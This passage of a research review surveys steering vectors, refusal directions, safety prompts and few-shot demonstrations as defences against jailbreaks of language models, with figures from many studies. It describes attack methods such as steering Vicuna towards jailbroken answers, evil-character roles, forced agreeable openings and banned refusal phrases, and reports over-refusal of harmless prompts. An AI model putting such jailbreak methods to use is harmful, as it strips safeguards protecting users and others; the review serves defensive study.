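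| Fine-tuning on the examples | 52.78% | 61.35 | 48.94% | 57.32 |
| In-context vector | 34.77% | 65.76 | 39.54% | 65.97 |

The vector reduced toxicity far more than the same five examples did in the prompt, but the rewrites it produced overlapped less with the human ones. Increasing λ, which sets the vector's strength, lowered both toxicity and overlap. Part of the vector's advantage is that a developer can increase its strength, while the effect of examples in a prompt is limited by the model's attention to them.

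Adding the vector only at Falcon's last layer cut toxicity to 38.37%, almost as much as adding it at every layer, while adding it only at the first or a middle layer left toxicity above 78%. A fixed vector at the end of the network changes each token's score by a roughly fixed amount, so much of the effect may come from making offensive words less likely. Function vectors instead have most of their effect in early and middle layers, so the two kinds of vector probably influence the answer by different means, even when they are built from similar examples.

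Liu and colleagues' closest test to refusal steered the model towards unsafe behaviour. They used five examples of jailbroken behaviour on Vicuna-7B and counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, after checking by hand that the answers were coherent. With the examples in the prompt, 44% of attacks succeeded. With the vector made from them, 50% succeeded at λ = 0.10 and 99% at λ = 0.20. A vector made from refusals might be just as strong, but getting a safety-trained model to comply is a different problem from getting it to refuse only when it should.

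Brumley and colleagues compared in-context vectors with function vectors. In-context vectors did better on tasks that call for a broad change of manner, where function vectors did poorly. On Llama 2-Chat 7B, 23.8% of continuations had positive sentiment without steering, compared with 15.4% with the function vector and 86.5% with the in-context vector. But the in-context vector also made the text less fluent, lowering a measure of its variety from 3.52 to 2.37, where lower values mean more repetition. One steered answer to a toxic sentence was just "A:" repeated many times.

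A toxicity classifier or a judge looking for harmful content would probably pass that answer. Brumley and colleagues therefore left the most repetitive answers out of the accuracy score. Examples written as plain sentences, without the question-and-answer layout, gave more fluent text but weaker steering. When the task was to capitalize a word, changing the layout of the examples raised the in-context vector's accuracy from 25.9% to 66.5%, while the function vector reached 97.1%. Results also varied a lot with the choice of examples. The effect of a vector made from refusals will probably depend on such details too, so it is worth checking that the model still writes sensible text.

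### Directions from requests alone

A vector can increase refusals without any example answers. *Jailbreak Antidote* records the hidden state at the last token of harmful and harmless requests and finds the direction along which these states vary most at each layer. It then sets all but the 5% of entries with the largest absolute values to zero and adds the result to the hidden state at the last token. Changing only these entries gave nearly the same protection as changing every entry and did less harm to ordinary answers, but changing 0.5% was too few to help.

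In the seven models with usable figures, this method blocked 78.0% to 100% of harmful prompts across ten jailbreaks, compared with 55.4% to 71.7% for in-context defence. Llama-3-8B, the model that gained most from safe examples, blocked 99.4% with its hidden states adjusted. Quality on ordinary requests stayed close to that of the undefended model, with scores of 47.4% to 53.5%, where 50% means no difference. The comparison somewhat favours the vector, because its strength and sparsity could be adjusted while the examples were used as originally proposed. The tests of ordinary requests also didn't focus on harmless ones that sound dangerous, and the researchers acknowledge that a stronger vector can make a model refuse borderline requests.

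These results make it more important to test SafeInfer against a control vector. If harmful and harmless requests are enough to find a direction that produces refusals, a vector from prompts full of harmful questions might work partly because of the questions, and the safe answers might add little.

A fixed push towards refusal does nothing for people whose harmless requests the model already declines. Cao, Yang and Zhao, in *SCANS*, address this by choosing the sign of the push separately for each request. They compute a refusal direction r at each layer from 64 harmful and 64 harmless requests and apply

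h̃ = h + σ · α · r

where α is the strength and σ is +1 for a request that appears harmful and −1 for one that appears harmless. To set σ, the software appends a compliant opening such as "Sure" to the request and records how the hidden state changes between the end of the request and the end of that opening. If the change is similar enough to the average change for known harmful requests, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 in Llama 2 7B, σ is +1.

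Llama 2 7B's refusal rate fell from 58.0% to 9.2% on safe XSTest prompts and from 100% to 93.5% on unsafe ones. Vicuna-7B's fell from 20.8% to 5.6% on safe prompts and from 88.0% to 87.0% on unsafe ones. Vicuna's d′, a signal detection measure of how well its refusals separate unsafe from safe prompts, rose from about 2.0 to 2.7. This improvement comes from the step that classifies the request, since the vector only makes refusal more or less likely.

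That step is sensitive to its threshold. In Llama 2 7B, lowering it from 0.75 to 0.70 raised refusals of safe prompts to 33.2%, and raising it to 0.80 cut refusals of unsafe prompts to 71.0%. Cao and colleagues chose 0.75 based on these results, so the threshold is partly tuned to the benchmark, and a new set of requests might need a different one. Steering also reduced Llama 2 7B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 47.2% to 40.5%. The 13-billion-parameter version lost only 0.6 points.

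Cao and colleagues also tested where to steer. They grouped Llama 2 7B's layers into early, middle and late, and checked which words the refusal direction favoured in each group. It favoured words such as "cannot" and "reject" only in the middle layers, 10 to 20. Steering the early layers, up to layer 9, ruined the model's fluency. SafeInfer adds a different vector, much more gently, at layer 9 of the same model, but that layer was chosen for word tasks and may be too early for refusal.

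### Safety costs of steering

Steering vectors can make a model less safe even when they have nothing to do with safety. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) steered three models towards or away from accepting correction, seeking power and expressing self-awareness, then measured how often jailbreaks worked. The table gives average attack success rates.

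| Model | No steering | Steering | Refusal direction removed from the vector | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The averages hide some much larger effects. In the worst case for Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised the rate from 4.7% to 51.2%.

Projecting the refusal direction out of the vector repaired only a small part of the damage in two of the models and less than half in Qwen2.5-14B. This suggests that the vectors do harm only partly by opposing that direction. Li and Kasneci therefore searched for a better direction to remove. They optimized it to keep refusal words likely on harmful prompts while preserving the steering's intended effect and not increasing refusals of harmless prompts. Removing this learned direction brought the rate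 of compliance with harmful prompts close to or below that of the unsteered model.

This may explain SafeInfer's uneven results. Its vector includes everything its 100 prompts have in common, and some of that could weaken refusal while the rest strengthens it. The balance might differ between models and between sets of questions, which would explain why the vector helps Llama 2 but harms Mistral on HarmEval. Nobody has tested this on SafeInfer, though the same optimization could be run on its vector.

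### Different jailbreaks, one vector

A fixed vector moves every hidden state by the same amount, but some jailbreaks need a larger shift than others before the model refuses them. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal reading is above 3. A plain harmful request might have a reading of 5, a harmful request inside a story 2.5, one written in cipher 0.5, and a harmless question about killing a Python process 1. Adding 1 to every reading is enough to make the model refuse the story request. Making it refuse the cipher request takes more than 2.5, which also makes it refuse the Python question.

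Real hidden states show some of this spread. *Jailbreak Antidote* finds that, in Llama-3.1-8B, prompts from PAIR and GCG form separate clusters in early layers and lie between harmful and harmless requests in deeper ones. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plots seven jailbreak families in the same model and finds that they occupy different regions, with some overlapping harmless prompts, including those from XSTest. Its defence, which uses no fixed direction, tracks how diffuse the model's attention is during the reply, compares this with its attention while reading the prompt, and scales down or even reverses one layer's updates when attention stays unusually diffuse.

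Dang and colleagues caution that the plots don't settle whether a shared safety direction exists. The plots compress thousands of dimensions into three, so groups that overlap in them may be well separated in the full space. Jailbreaks in different regions could still respond to a push in the same direction. The results of *Jailbreak Antidote* suggest that many do, since steering along one direction per layer, computed without any jailbreaks, raised the average block rate across ten attacks in every model tested.

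## Whether examples and steering vectors act on the same internal quantity

Examples in a prompt and steering vectors can shift a model's answers in the same direction, and one theory is that both do so by changing the same quantity inside the model. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, call this quantity the model's belief in a hidden concept, such as a personality it could adopt. Their formula fits the answers of several models very well. However, direct comparisons of hidden states have found large differences between the two methods at the layer where researchers add the vector. No published study appears to have made such a comparison for refusal examples.

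### Evidence and prior belief

Let c be a concept, say "answer as a psychopath would", and let c′ be every other way of answering. Bayes' rule, written in logarithms, gives

log odds of c = log prior odds + log evidence ratio

The odds are the probability of c divided by the probability of c′, so log odds of 0 mean c has a probability of 50%. The prior odds are the odds before the model has processed any examples, and the evidence ratio compares how well c and c′ explain the examples.

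If every example fits c and not c′, N examples should give N times as much evidence for c over c′ as one example does. Earlier studies found that later examples add less than earlier ones, so Bigelow and colleagues multiply the total by N^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. The evidence from N examples is then γN^(1−α), where γ is the evidence from a single example.

For steering, they assume that a hidden state is a sum of concept directions at nearly right angles to each other, and that the log odds of c rise in a straight line with the amount of its direction d in the hidden state. Adding m·d then raises the log odds by a·m, where the constant a depends on the length of d. The rise is the same whatever the prompt contains, which is why Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change to the prior. With b for the log prior odds before steering, the whole formula is

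log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The model switches to the concept when the log odds pass 0. Solving for N gives the switching point:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

If b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the evidence is the square root of N, so the model needs 16 examples to reach log odds of 0. If steering adds 1 to the log odds, the examples have to supply only 3, which takes 9 examples. If steering subtracts 1, they have to supply 5, which takes 25. The table shows the probability of an answer that fits the concept.

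| Examples | Steering subtracts 1 | No steering | Steering adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 9 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% |
| 25 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% |
| 64 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 99.3% |

The vector that adds 1 to the log odds raises the probability by 23 percentage points with 16 examples, but by only 3 points with no examples and 1 point with 64. If refusal worked this way, the measured benefit of a vector, or of adding another refusal to the prompt, would depend heavily on how likely the model already was to refuse the test requests.

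The theory that Wei and colleagues proposed for refusals is also Bayesian, but it gives every example equal weight. Neither that theory nor this formula, despite its diminishing returns, explains why the second refusal did so little in their experiments. For a mixture of examples, the derivation multiplies γN^(−α) by the number of examples that fit the concept minus the number that don't. With ten harmful examples in the prompt, the second refusal should move the log odds at least 80% as far as the first, for any α from 0 to 1. In the measurements on Vicuna, it moved them less than a tenth as far. The comparison is rough, because those figures average over requests of very different difficulty and the formula ignores the order of the examples. Still, a formula that works for uniform runs of persona answers may not carry over to prompts that mix refusals with harmful answers.

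### Tests on personas

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas that chat models rarely adopt: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona's data set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?" The examples were earlier questions with answers that fit the persona. "Yes" fits the persona in half of the questions, so a vector that merely favoured "Yes" would not raise the score.

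Each steering vector was the mean hidden state for answers that fit the persona minus the mean for answers that didn't. Both the vector's strength and the number of examples (0 to 128) were varied. For each setting, the probability of the answer that fit the persona was averaged over 100 sampled sequences of examples. This gave 725 averages for each pairing of a persona with a language model, and only four numbers (a, b, γ and α) were fitted to them.

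To check the predictions, the researchers repeatedly left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the missing results. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. For the switching point, the correlations were 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97, in the same order. The formula also worked for Llama-3.1-70B (0.98), which took on the personas after only a few examples, and for a task in which the examples swapped the labels of positive, neutral and negative sentences (0.96). It did somewhat worse on traits that models adopt readily, such as an interest in science (0.87).

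These are good results for such a simple formula, and they support the claim that examples and steering add up in log odds. But the test was less demanding than the correlations make it look. The steering strengths left out of the fit mostly lay between others that were included, and the fit included every number of examples. Many of the probabilities were also close to 100%, where any curve that levels off will fit well. Bigelow and colleagues gave those values less weight during fitting for this reason. They also note that the formula describes averages better than individual prompts.

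Refusal differs from these personas in two ways that matter when applying the formula. A persona question has two possible answers, which can be told apart by the first word, whereas a model asked for something harmful can refuse, help, help a little or change the subject. The concept is also less clear, because a formula with one concept and its complement can't distinguish "decline everything" from "decline what is harmful". Bigelow and colleagues list the restriction to binary concepts as a limitation.

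### Results that fit less well

Steering had a linear effect only over a limited range. Beyond a certain strength, which varied between personas, the probability of a fitting answer fell back towards 50%, even with many examples in the prompt, where the formula predicts nearly 100%. The models had probably stopped answering sensibly, as models often do under very strong steering.

Steering also had a clear effect in only one or a few layers. The best layer was 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, 14 in Qwen and 20 in Gemma. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect on behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this model might represent belief non-linearly, that their method of making vectors might have failed, or that the model might not represent the concept. All three are possible, but a theory is hard to refute if any of them can be used to explain a negative result.

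The finding hardest to reconcile with a shared internal quantity comes from steering vectors computed with examples present. Researchers usually compute a steering vector from a single question and its answer. Bigelow and colleagues also computed vectors for psychopathy in Llama-3.1-8B with up to 128 examples before the question. If examples strengthen the belief that steering acts on, these vectors should work at least as well. The vectors got longer, but after the researchers scaled them all to the same length, those made with examples had a weaker effect than the single-question vector. Adding just one example also sharply reduced their similarity in direction to that vector.

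This is the closest the study comes to examining hidden states with examples in the prompt, and it is evidence against both methods using the same fixed direction. When an answer doesn't fit the examples, the hidden state after it may also encode that mismatch, which would mix a second signal into the vector. The same problem could affect SafeInfer, which builds its vector from prompts with ten refusals each, although SafeInfer averages the outputs of attention heads instead of subtracting whole hidden states.

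### Similar answers from different hidden states

A good fit to the outputs doesn't show where in the model the belief is, or that there is only one. The model's final matrix gives each token a score, and the difference between two scores is the log odds of one token against the other, so separate contributions to the scores add up in log odds. Examples acting through attention heads in late layers and a vector acting through layer 12 would therefore produce the same formula if neither interfered with the other.

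If examples and steering vectors act on the same internal quantity, we can make a stronger prediction, that N examples should increase the amount of the concept direction in the hidden state by as much as a vector of strength γN^(1−α)/a does. In the worked case, with a = 1, 16 examples should match a vector of strength 4. Bigelow and colleagues didn't compare these two increases.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, made this kind of comparison for function vectors. They gave a Qwen model and a Llama model ten examples of a word task, with the answers either correct or shuffled between the examples. Qwen's task was to change present-tense verbs to the past tense, and Llama's was to translate English into Spanish. At the layer where the function vector worked, they recorded the last token's hidden state for both versions of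 the prompt. The difference between the two states is the natural change, meaning the effect of correct examples on the hidden state at that point.

The median length of the natural change was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The function vectors that changed the answers had lengths of 210.80 and 20.22, making them 77 and 26 times as long. The researchers then started from shuffled examples and tried several changes to the last token's hidden state. The table shows how much each change favoured the right answer, as a percentage of the effect in the first row.

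| Change to the hidden state | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy from the correct prompt at this layer and all later ones | 100% | 100% |
| Copy from the correct prompt at this layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the function vector at full length | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Add the function vector, shortened to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |

So the vector didn't work by recreating the state that the examples produce at that layer. In Qwen, its effect wasn't specific to the task either. Three other directions of the same length, including another task's function vector, had effects of 61% to 67%, larger than the correct vector's effect, while a random direction reached 17.5%. In Llama, the other directions did almost nothing or made the right answer less likely.

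Shih and colleagues examined one token at one early layer (7 in Qwen and 8 in Llama), for one task per model, so their results don't rule out a shared quantity deeper in the network. The influence of the examples may arrive at later layers or pass through other tokens. That would help explain why Hendel and colleagues could trigger word tasks by copying a single hidden state from an intermediate layer. The prompts that received the copied state also contained no shuffled examples to compete with it.

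A second experiment in the same study shows how similar outputs can come from different changes to the hidden state. The researchers fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the position after each one. They then edited a small part of the hidden state at one written position without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model's next step followed the edited position 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind, showing that the model was computing from the stored value. On the first version, a function vector also produced the intended next step in 64.3% of new cases, but only 5.7% to 13.4% of the vector, measured by squared length, lay in the part of the hidden state that stored the position.

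Later layers may bring the effects of the two methods closer together. Heyman and Vandeputte compared the changes that steering makes to hidden states with those that a prompt makes. Their error score is 0 for a perfect copy of the prompt's effect and 1 for no steering. In Llama-3.2-3B, with prompts that asked for flattery, vectors added at a single layer scored above 1 at that layer, so they left the hidden states less like the prompted ones than no steering would have. A few layers later, the error dropped below 1. Constant vectors added at every layer and trained to imitate the prompt's effect came much closer to it, even though a prompt affects some tokens far more than others. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute the steering effect to the appropriate tokens.

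This is the best sign so far that prompts and vectors can converge on similar hidden states, but the prompts contained instructions rather than examples. One direction per layer was also not enough for some instructions about answer format. For those instructions, vectors trained to copy the prompt's hidden states often did worse than vectors trained only to produce the right text.

### Reading a trait before the answer

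Persona vectors allow a more direct measurement because they give a reading for a character trait while the model processes the prompt. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced them in 2025, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the method. A strong language model generates pairs of system prompts, one to bring out a trait such as flattery and one to suppress it. The model under study answers questions under both, and the persona vector is the difference between its average hidden states over the two sets of answers. The standard set that Heyman and Vandeputte used has 20 questions for making each vector, with five instructions to bring out the trait and five to suppress it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) extends the approach to 240 traits.

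A developer can monitor the trait by projecting the hidden state of the last prompt token onto the vector. According to Lambert, this projection predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the answer, before the model has generated any of it. Adding the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) sets two requirements for claiming that a direction represents something: its value must predict a behaviour, and manipulating it must change that behaviour. Persona vectors meet both. To show that a given prompt works through the vector, researchers would also have to keep the prompt but cancel the rise it causes in the value along that vector. Researchers derive the vectors from contrasting system prompts, so we would expect similar prompts to raise it. Examples that show a trait without naming it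 would be a stricter test.

The token at which the hidden state is measured also matters. *Neural Transparency* (2025) scores system prompts with persona vectors, using 25 prompts per trait across five levels of intensity. It measures at the last token of the system prompt, before the user's question. That suits a tool for previewing a chatbot's personality, but a safe demonstration is only useful if its effect reaches the harmful request that follows.

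Examples can also move hidden states a long way without changing the quantity being measured. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) studies models that process random walks on a graph. As the number of examples grew, the average hidden state shifted steadily, but almost at right angles to the part of the hidden state that represents the graph. That part moved too, most between no examples and a few. The psychopathy vector's sudden change in direction after one example looks similar. Both results suggest that a direction estimated without examples may be the wrong one to use once examples are present, so anyone who measures refusal under safe demonstrations should estimate the refusal direction both with and without them.

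### Written safety prompts

Written safety prompts resemble safe demonstrations in that both put safety text before the request, and they are the closest case researchers have measured inside the model. Zheng and colleagues used paired questions to measure how these prompts move the last token's hidden state at the top layer. They sampled 20 answers to each question and fitted a direction along which refusals became more likely. The three safety prompts moved the questions' hidden states in similar directions, usually with some component along this refusal direction and most clearly for harmful questions. The table shows the prompts' effect on answers, averaged over the eight models.

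| Safety prompt | Harmful questions answered | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 1.4% |
| Llama 2's official prompt | 5.4% | 7.9% |
| Mistral's official prompt | 8.4% | 5.1% |
| Shortened Llama 2 prompt | 12.6% | 6.1% |

The averages hide large differences. The first version of Mistral-7B answered 65% of the harmful questions without a safety prompt, 20% with Llama 2's official prompt and 55% with the shortened one. Prompts that move hidden states in a similar direction therefore don't necessarily give similar protection.

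The models' answers also suggest a general push towards refusal. In Vicuna, Llama 2's official prompt raised refusals of harmful questions from 79% to 95% and refusals of harmless ones from 1% to 8%. d′, which measures how well refusals separate the two kinds of question, stayed at about 3.1, while c fell from 0.8 to −0.1. A lower c means that the model refuses more readily. CodeLlama shows the same pattern. With 100 questions of each kind, one or two different answers can shift these figures noticeably, but neither model shows any sign of better separation.

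However, the measurement is taken at the top layer, where only the final matrix is applied to the hidden state before the next word is chosen. A direction that predicts refusal there comes close to measuring the answer's first word. It provides little evidence about what the safety prompt changed earlier in the network, and the same measurement under safe demonstrations would have the same weakness.

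Zheng and colleagues replaced the text of a safety prompt with trainable vectors, initialized from the written prompt, and kept the model's weights fixed. Training raised the refusal reading for harmful questions and lowered it for harmless ones. Averaged over the eight models, compliance with AdvBench requests fell from 10.3% with Llama 2's written prompt to 1.4% with the trained one, and refusals of new harmless questions fell from 7.1% to 2.0%. When the researchers left out the part of the training that targeted the refusal reading, compliance was still 10.0%.

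Training a prompt to move this reading changes behaviour in the intended way on both harmful and harmless questions, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But a trained prompt can also change much else in the hidden states, and the experiment doesn't show that ordinary safety text works through the same shift.

### No direct test with safe demonstrations

No published study appears to have measured activations along the refusal direction with and without safe demonstrations in the prompt, or to have cancelled the demonstrations' effect on them. A full causal test would measure the shift that the demonstrations produce, remove it while keeping the demonstrations in the prompt, and add it when they are absent. The closest results each cover part of this test.

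| Study | Text in the prompt | Part of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Bigelow and colleagues | Persona examples | Insert, but with a vector of chosen strength instead of the examples' own shift |
| Shih and colleagues | Examples of word tasks | Measure and insert; inserting the natural shift at one layer failed |
| Heyman and Vandeputte | Instructions to show a trait | Measure; insert a trained imitation of the shift |
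| Persona vectors, as Lambert describes them | Prompts that bring out a trait | Measure; insert, with a vector of chosen strength |
| Zheng and colleagues | Written safety prompts | Measure; train a prompt to enlarge the shift |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | Harmful examples | Measure |

None of these studies removed the shift while leaving the text in place. Hendel and colleagues came close for word tasks when they injected one task's vector while another task's examples stayed in the prompt. The nearest result for safety text comes from Arditi and colleagues, who removed the whole refusal direction from Llama 2 and found that its safety guidelines still prevented most unsafe answers. Safe demonstrations might also work without that direction.

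Newer studies of the refusal direction vary other parts of the prompt. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) computes a refusal-related direction from 64 scenes, each written once as a statement and once as a question. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) estimates the direction from 450 harmful and 450 harmless requests, each sent as a single turn under the same one-line system prompt. If refusal depends on persona, as its title states, the results on personas matter more for safe demonstrations, because a series of refusals could change which character the model adopts and therefore what it refuses. That link also needs to be tested with the refusals in the prompt.

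The Bayesian formula adds a prediction to the causal test. Suppose a vector moves the refusal reading by as much as two refusals in the prompt do. If both act on the same quantity, the refusal rates should match, and using both together should roughly double the change in log odds. If the vector has to be dozens of times longer before it has any effect, as in the word tasks, the examples work some other way at that layer.

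## System prompts, attack types and reasoning modes

Most chat products already have a system prompt, so developers usually add safe demonstrations to existing written instructions. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, by Yanshu Wang and colleagues at Peking University, tests whether the wording of those instructions changes the examples' effect. Its main claim is that examples strengthen a prompt about the model's role and weaken a prompt about its task. The results support the claim about task prompts better than the claim about role prompts.

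### Two prompts and two kinds of example

The role prompt describes the model as a safe, helpful and harmless AI assistant that should put user safety first and politely refuse harmful requests. The task prompt instructs the model to give helpful, accurate and safe answers, and requires it to refuse requests that could harm people or society. Both prompts include an instruction to refuse, so they differ less than their names suggest.

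To each prompt, the researchers added either three benign demonstrations or three refusals. In one benign demonstration, the user asks for the capital of France and the assistant answers with a sentence about Paris. In one refusal, the user asks how to hack into someone's account, and the assistant declines because this is illegal and violates privacy.

The requests came from AdvBench (520), HarmBench (300), SG-Bench (1,442) and XSTest (450, more than half of them harmless). The researchers applied six jailbreaks to every request, which produced 3,120 prompts from AdvBench. Three give the model the role of a character without scruples. The others make it begin with an agreeable phrase, forbid the usual refusal phrases, or recast the request as poetry. A judge model then labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

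The table gives the percentage of safe answers on AdvBench under these attacks. Qwen3-8B appears twice because it can answer directly or reason first.

| Model | No prompt | Role prompt | Role + benign | Role + refusals | Task prompt | Task + benign | Task + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-7B | 84.3 | 94.9 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 97.8 | 82.4 |
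| Llama 2 7B | 86.5 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 83.0 | 92.8 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 79.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 52.0 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 72.5 | 61.5 |

Qwen-7B-Chat shows the claimed pattern most clearly. Refusal examples raised its safe rate under the role prompt from 94.6% to 99.1%, while three benign question-and-answer examples lowered it under the task prompt from 96.5% to 75.3%. This is below the 79.0% it scored with no system prompt, so the benign examples cancelled the benefit of the written safety instruction. The same happened to Llama 2.

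### How far the pattern holds

Under the role prompt, Yanshu Wang and colleagues report average gains of 2.0 points with benign examples and 2.2 with refusals. Under the task prompt, they report average losses of 6.6 and 8.7 points, respectively. The task-prompt averages include all five rows of the table, but the 2.2 leaves out the reasoning mode, and the 2.0 matches the average of only the three rows that improved. Over all five rows, the average role-prompt changes are +0.1 points with benign examples and −0.9 with refusals.

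Without the reasoning mode, the changes on AdvBench are +1.4 and +2.2 under the role prompt and −7.0 and −6.9 under the task prompt. The two prompts therefore differ in a like-for-like comparison, mostly because of the losses under the task prompt.

The gain under the role prompt disappears when results are averaged across all four test sets. The average change (± standard deviation) under that prompt is −0.6 ± 3.1 points for benign examples and −0.9 ± 5.4 for refusals. Under the task prompt, it is −3.0 ± 7.6 for benign examples and −4.0 ± 5.4 for refusals. The −0.6 average is negative only because of the reasoning mode, which lost 5.9 points on average while the other models gained 0.8.

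Individual models deviate from the pattern in both directions. When Qwen3-8B answered directly, adding refusals to the role prompt lowered its AdvBench score by 1.9 points, while adding benign examples to the task prompt raised it by 4.7. On HarmBench, adding examples to the task prompt raised its safe rate from 84.8% to 93.2%.

The earlier *SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) contradicts the claim about role prompts more directly. It added three benign examples from a general instruction dataset to a role prompt and tested it against six jailbreaks, most of them the same. The rate of unsafe answers rose in all ten open models, from an average of 15.5% to 24.1%, and from 4.0% to 10.6% in Llama 2 7B. It fell by about one percentage point in GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Yanshu Wang and colleagues write that the danger Mou and colleagues found is specific to task prompts, but the jailbreak tests in *SG-Bench*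 combined examples only with a role prompt. The studies used different examples and judges, which may explain the conflict. Until someone resolves it, developers shouldn't assume that a role prompt protects against the effect of benign examples.

The experiment also doesn't test examples without a system prompt. Benign examples might make Qwen-7B-Chat less safe regardless of the instructions, in which case the role prompt only reduces that effect. Tests of examples alone can't settle this because they used different examples and attacks.

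The retrieval method of Chen, Wei and colleagues is a partial counterexample to the claim about task prompts. It places refusals under an instruction that begins by describing the model's task as helping safely and ethically. Attacks using transferred suffixes succeeded 2.5% of the time on average, compared with 9.9% for fixed examples alone and 11.0% for a written reminder alone. But the retrieved examples resembled the request, and the researchers didn't test the instruction without them.

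Results also vary by attack, which the averages don't show. Without any defence, Pangu-7B gave safe answers to 98.5% of the poems and 97.3% of the prompts with an evil character, but only 63.1% of the prompts that force an agreeable opening. Its average gain of 4.3 points from benign examples could therefore come from a gain of about 26 points against one attack and none against the other five.

### Attention dilution and role reinforcement

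Yanshu Wang and colleagues explain the losses under the task prompt by attention dilution. If the instruction has L₀ tokens and the examples have L_F, the instruction's share of attention should fall roughly as

L₀ / (L₀ + L_F)

This is the same attention split, applied to an instruction and its examples, and it assumes that all tokens score about equally. But it applies to both prompts. The task prompt has 26 words and the role prompt has 22. If all three refusals are as long as the printed one, they add 66 words, which leaves the task prompt with 28% of the attention and the role prompt with 25%. The examples should then weaken the role prompt slightly more.

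The request also takes up attention. With a 200-word jailbreak after the examples, the task prompt's share of attention would fall only from 11.5% to 8.9%. That is a small drop to explain a 13.6-point loss in Qwen-7B-Chat, although it could matter if the model was already close to complying.

The researchers add that tokens at the start of a prompt receive extra attention, and that examples push the task instruction towards the middle, where models use information less reliably. But in their notation, the system prompt comes first in both conditions. They also attribute the larger average loss with refusals to the refusals being longer, yet the refusal example they print has 22 words, counting the question, and the benign example has 25.

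Length also can't explain why the content of the examples mattered so much. Under the task prompt, Llama 2 lost 9.7 points with benign examples and none with refusals, while Qwen3-8B gained 4.7 points with benign examples and lost 10.7 with refusals.

They explain the result with the role prompt as role reinforcement, a Bayesian argument much like that of Wei and colleagues. The role prompt makes safe behaviour probable from the start, and each refusal is further evidence for it. But the argument is not specific to role prompts. A refusal after a task prompt is equally good evidence of a safe assistant, so it should help there too.

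Benign examples are a second problem for the argument. A safe assistant and an unsafe one would both say that Paris is the capital of France, so that answer should barely change the odds that the assistant is safe. Yet under the role prompt, Pangu-7B gained slightly more from benign examples than from refusals. Perhaps ordinary exchanges strengthen a broader assistant role that includes refusing, but the argument doesn't establish that.

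Yanshu Wang and colleagues inferred attention dilution from the safe rates. They didn't measure attention, which they acknowledge would give stronger confirmation. Mou and colleagues visualized a gradient-based attention score on sample prompts. For a plain request for a bomb-making tutorial, the score was highest on "write" and "tutorial", and adding a jailbreak prefix shifted much of the attention away from those words. The visualization shows attention to the request rather than to a safety instruction, and it doesn't show that the shift caused the unsafe answers.

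Several experiments could separate the two explanations:

- Replace the examples with neutral text of the same length. Dilution predicts the same loss under the task prompt, while role reinforcement predicts no gain under the role prompt.
- Keep the examples but repeat the task instruction after them, or raise its attention scores as Yang and colleagues did for control prefixes. If dilution caused the loss, the safe rate should recover.
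- Present the same exchanges as a transcript of somebody else's conversation. The length stays nearly the same, but the model no longer sees itself in the role, so any gain from role reinforcement should shrink.
- Vary the number of examples. Both accounts predict a steady change, but the experiment always used three.

### Reasoning modes

Adding examples to either system prompt made Qwen3-8B less safe in its reasoning mode. Refusal examples lowered its safe rate by 13.2 points under the role prompt and 15.9 under the task prompt, and benign examples lowered it by about 5 under each. Some of this isn't specific to reasoning, since refusal examples under the task prompt also lowered the direct mode's safe rate by 10.7 points. With the role prompt and refusal examples together, 77.6% of the reasoning mode's answers were still safe, compared with 52.0% with no defence.

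Reasoning lowered safety even without examples. Under attack and without a system prompt, Qwen3-8B's share of safe answers fell from 75.6% in direct mode to 52.0% in reasoning mode, and Pangu-7B's fell from 84.3% to 42.1%. On plain harmful requests, 75.0% of Pangu-7B's answers in reasoning mode were safe, but the researchers counted 86.2% as refusals, so at least 11% must have counted as both refusals and unsafe. The judge may have found harmful detail in reasoning that ended in a refusal. If so, part of the gap between the two modes depends on whether the reasoning is scored.

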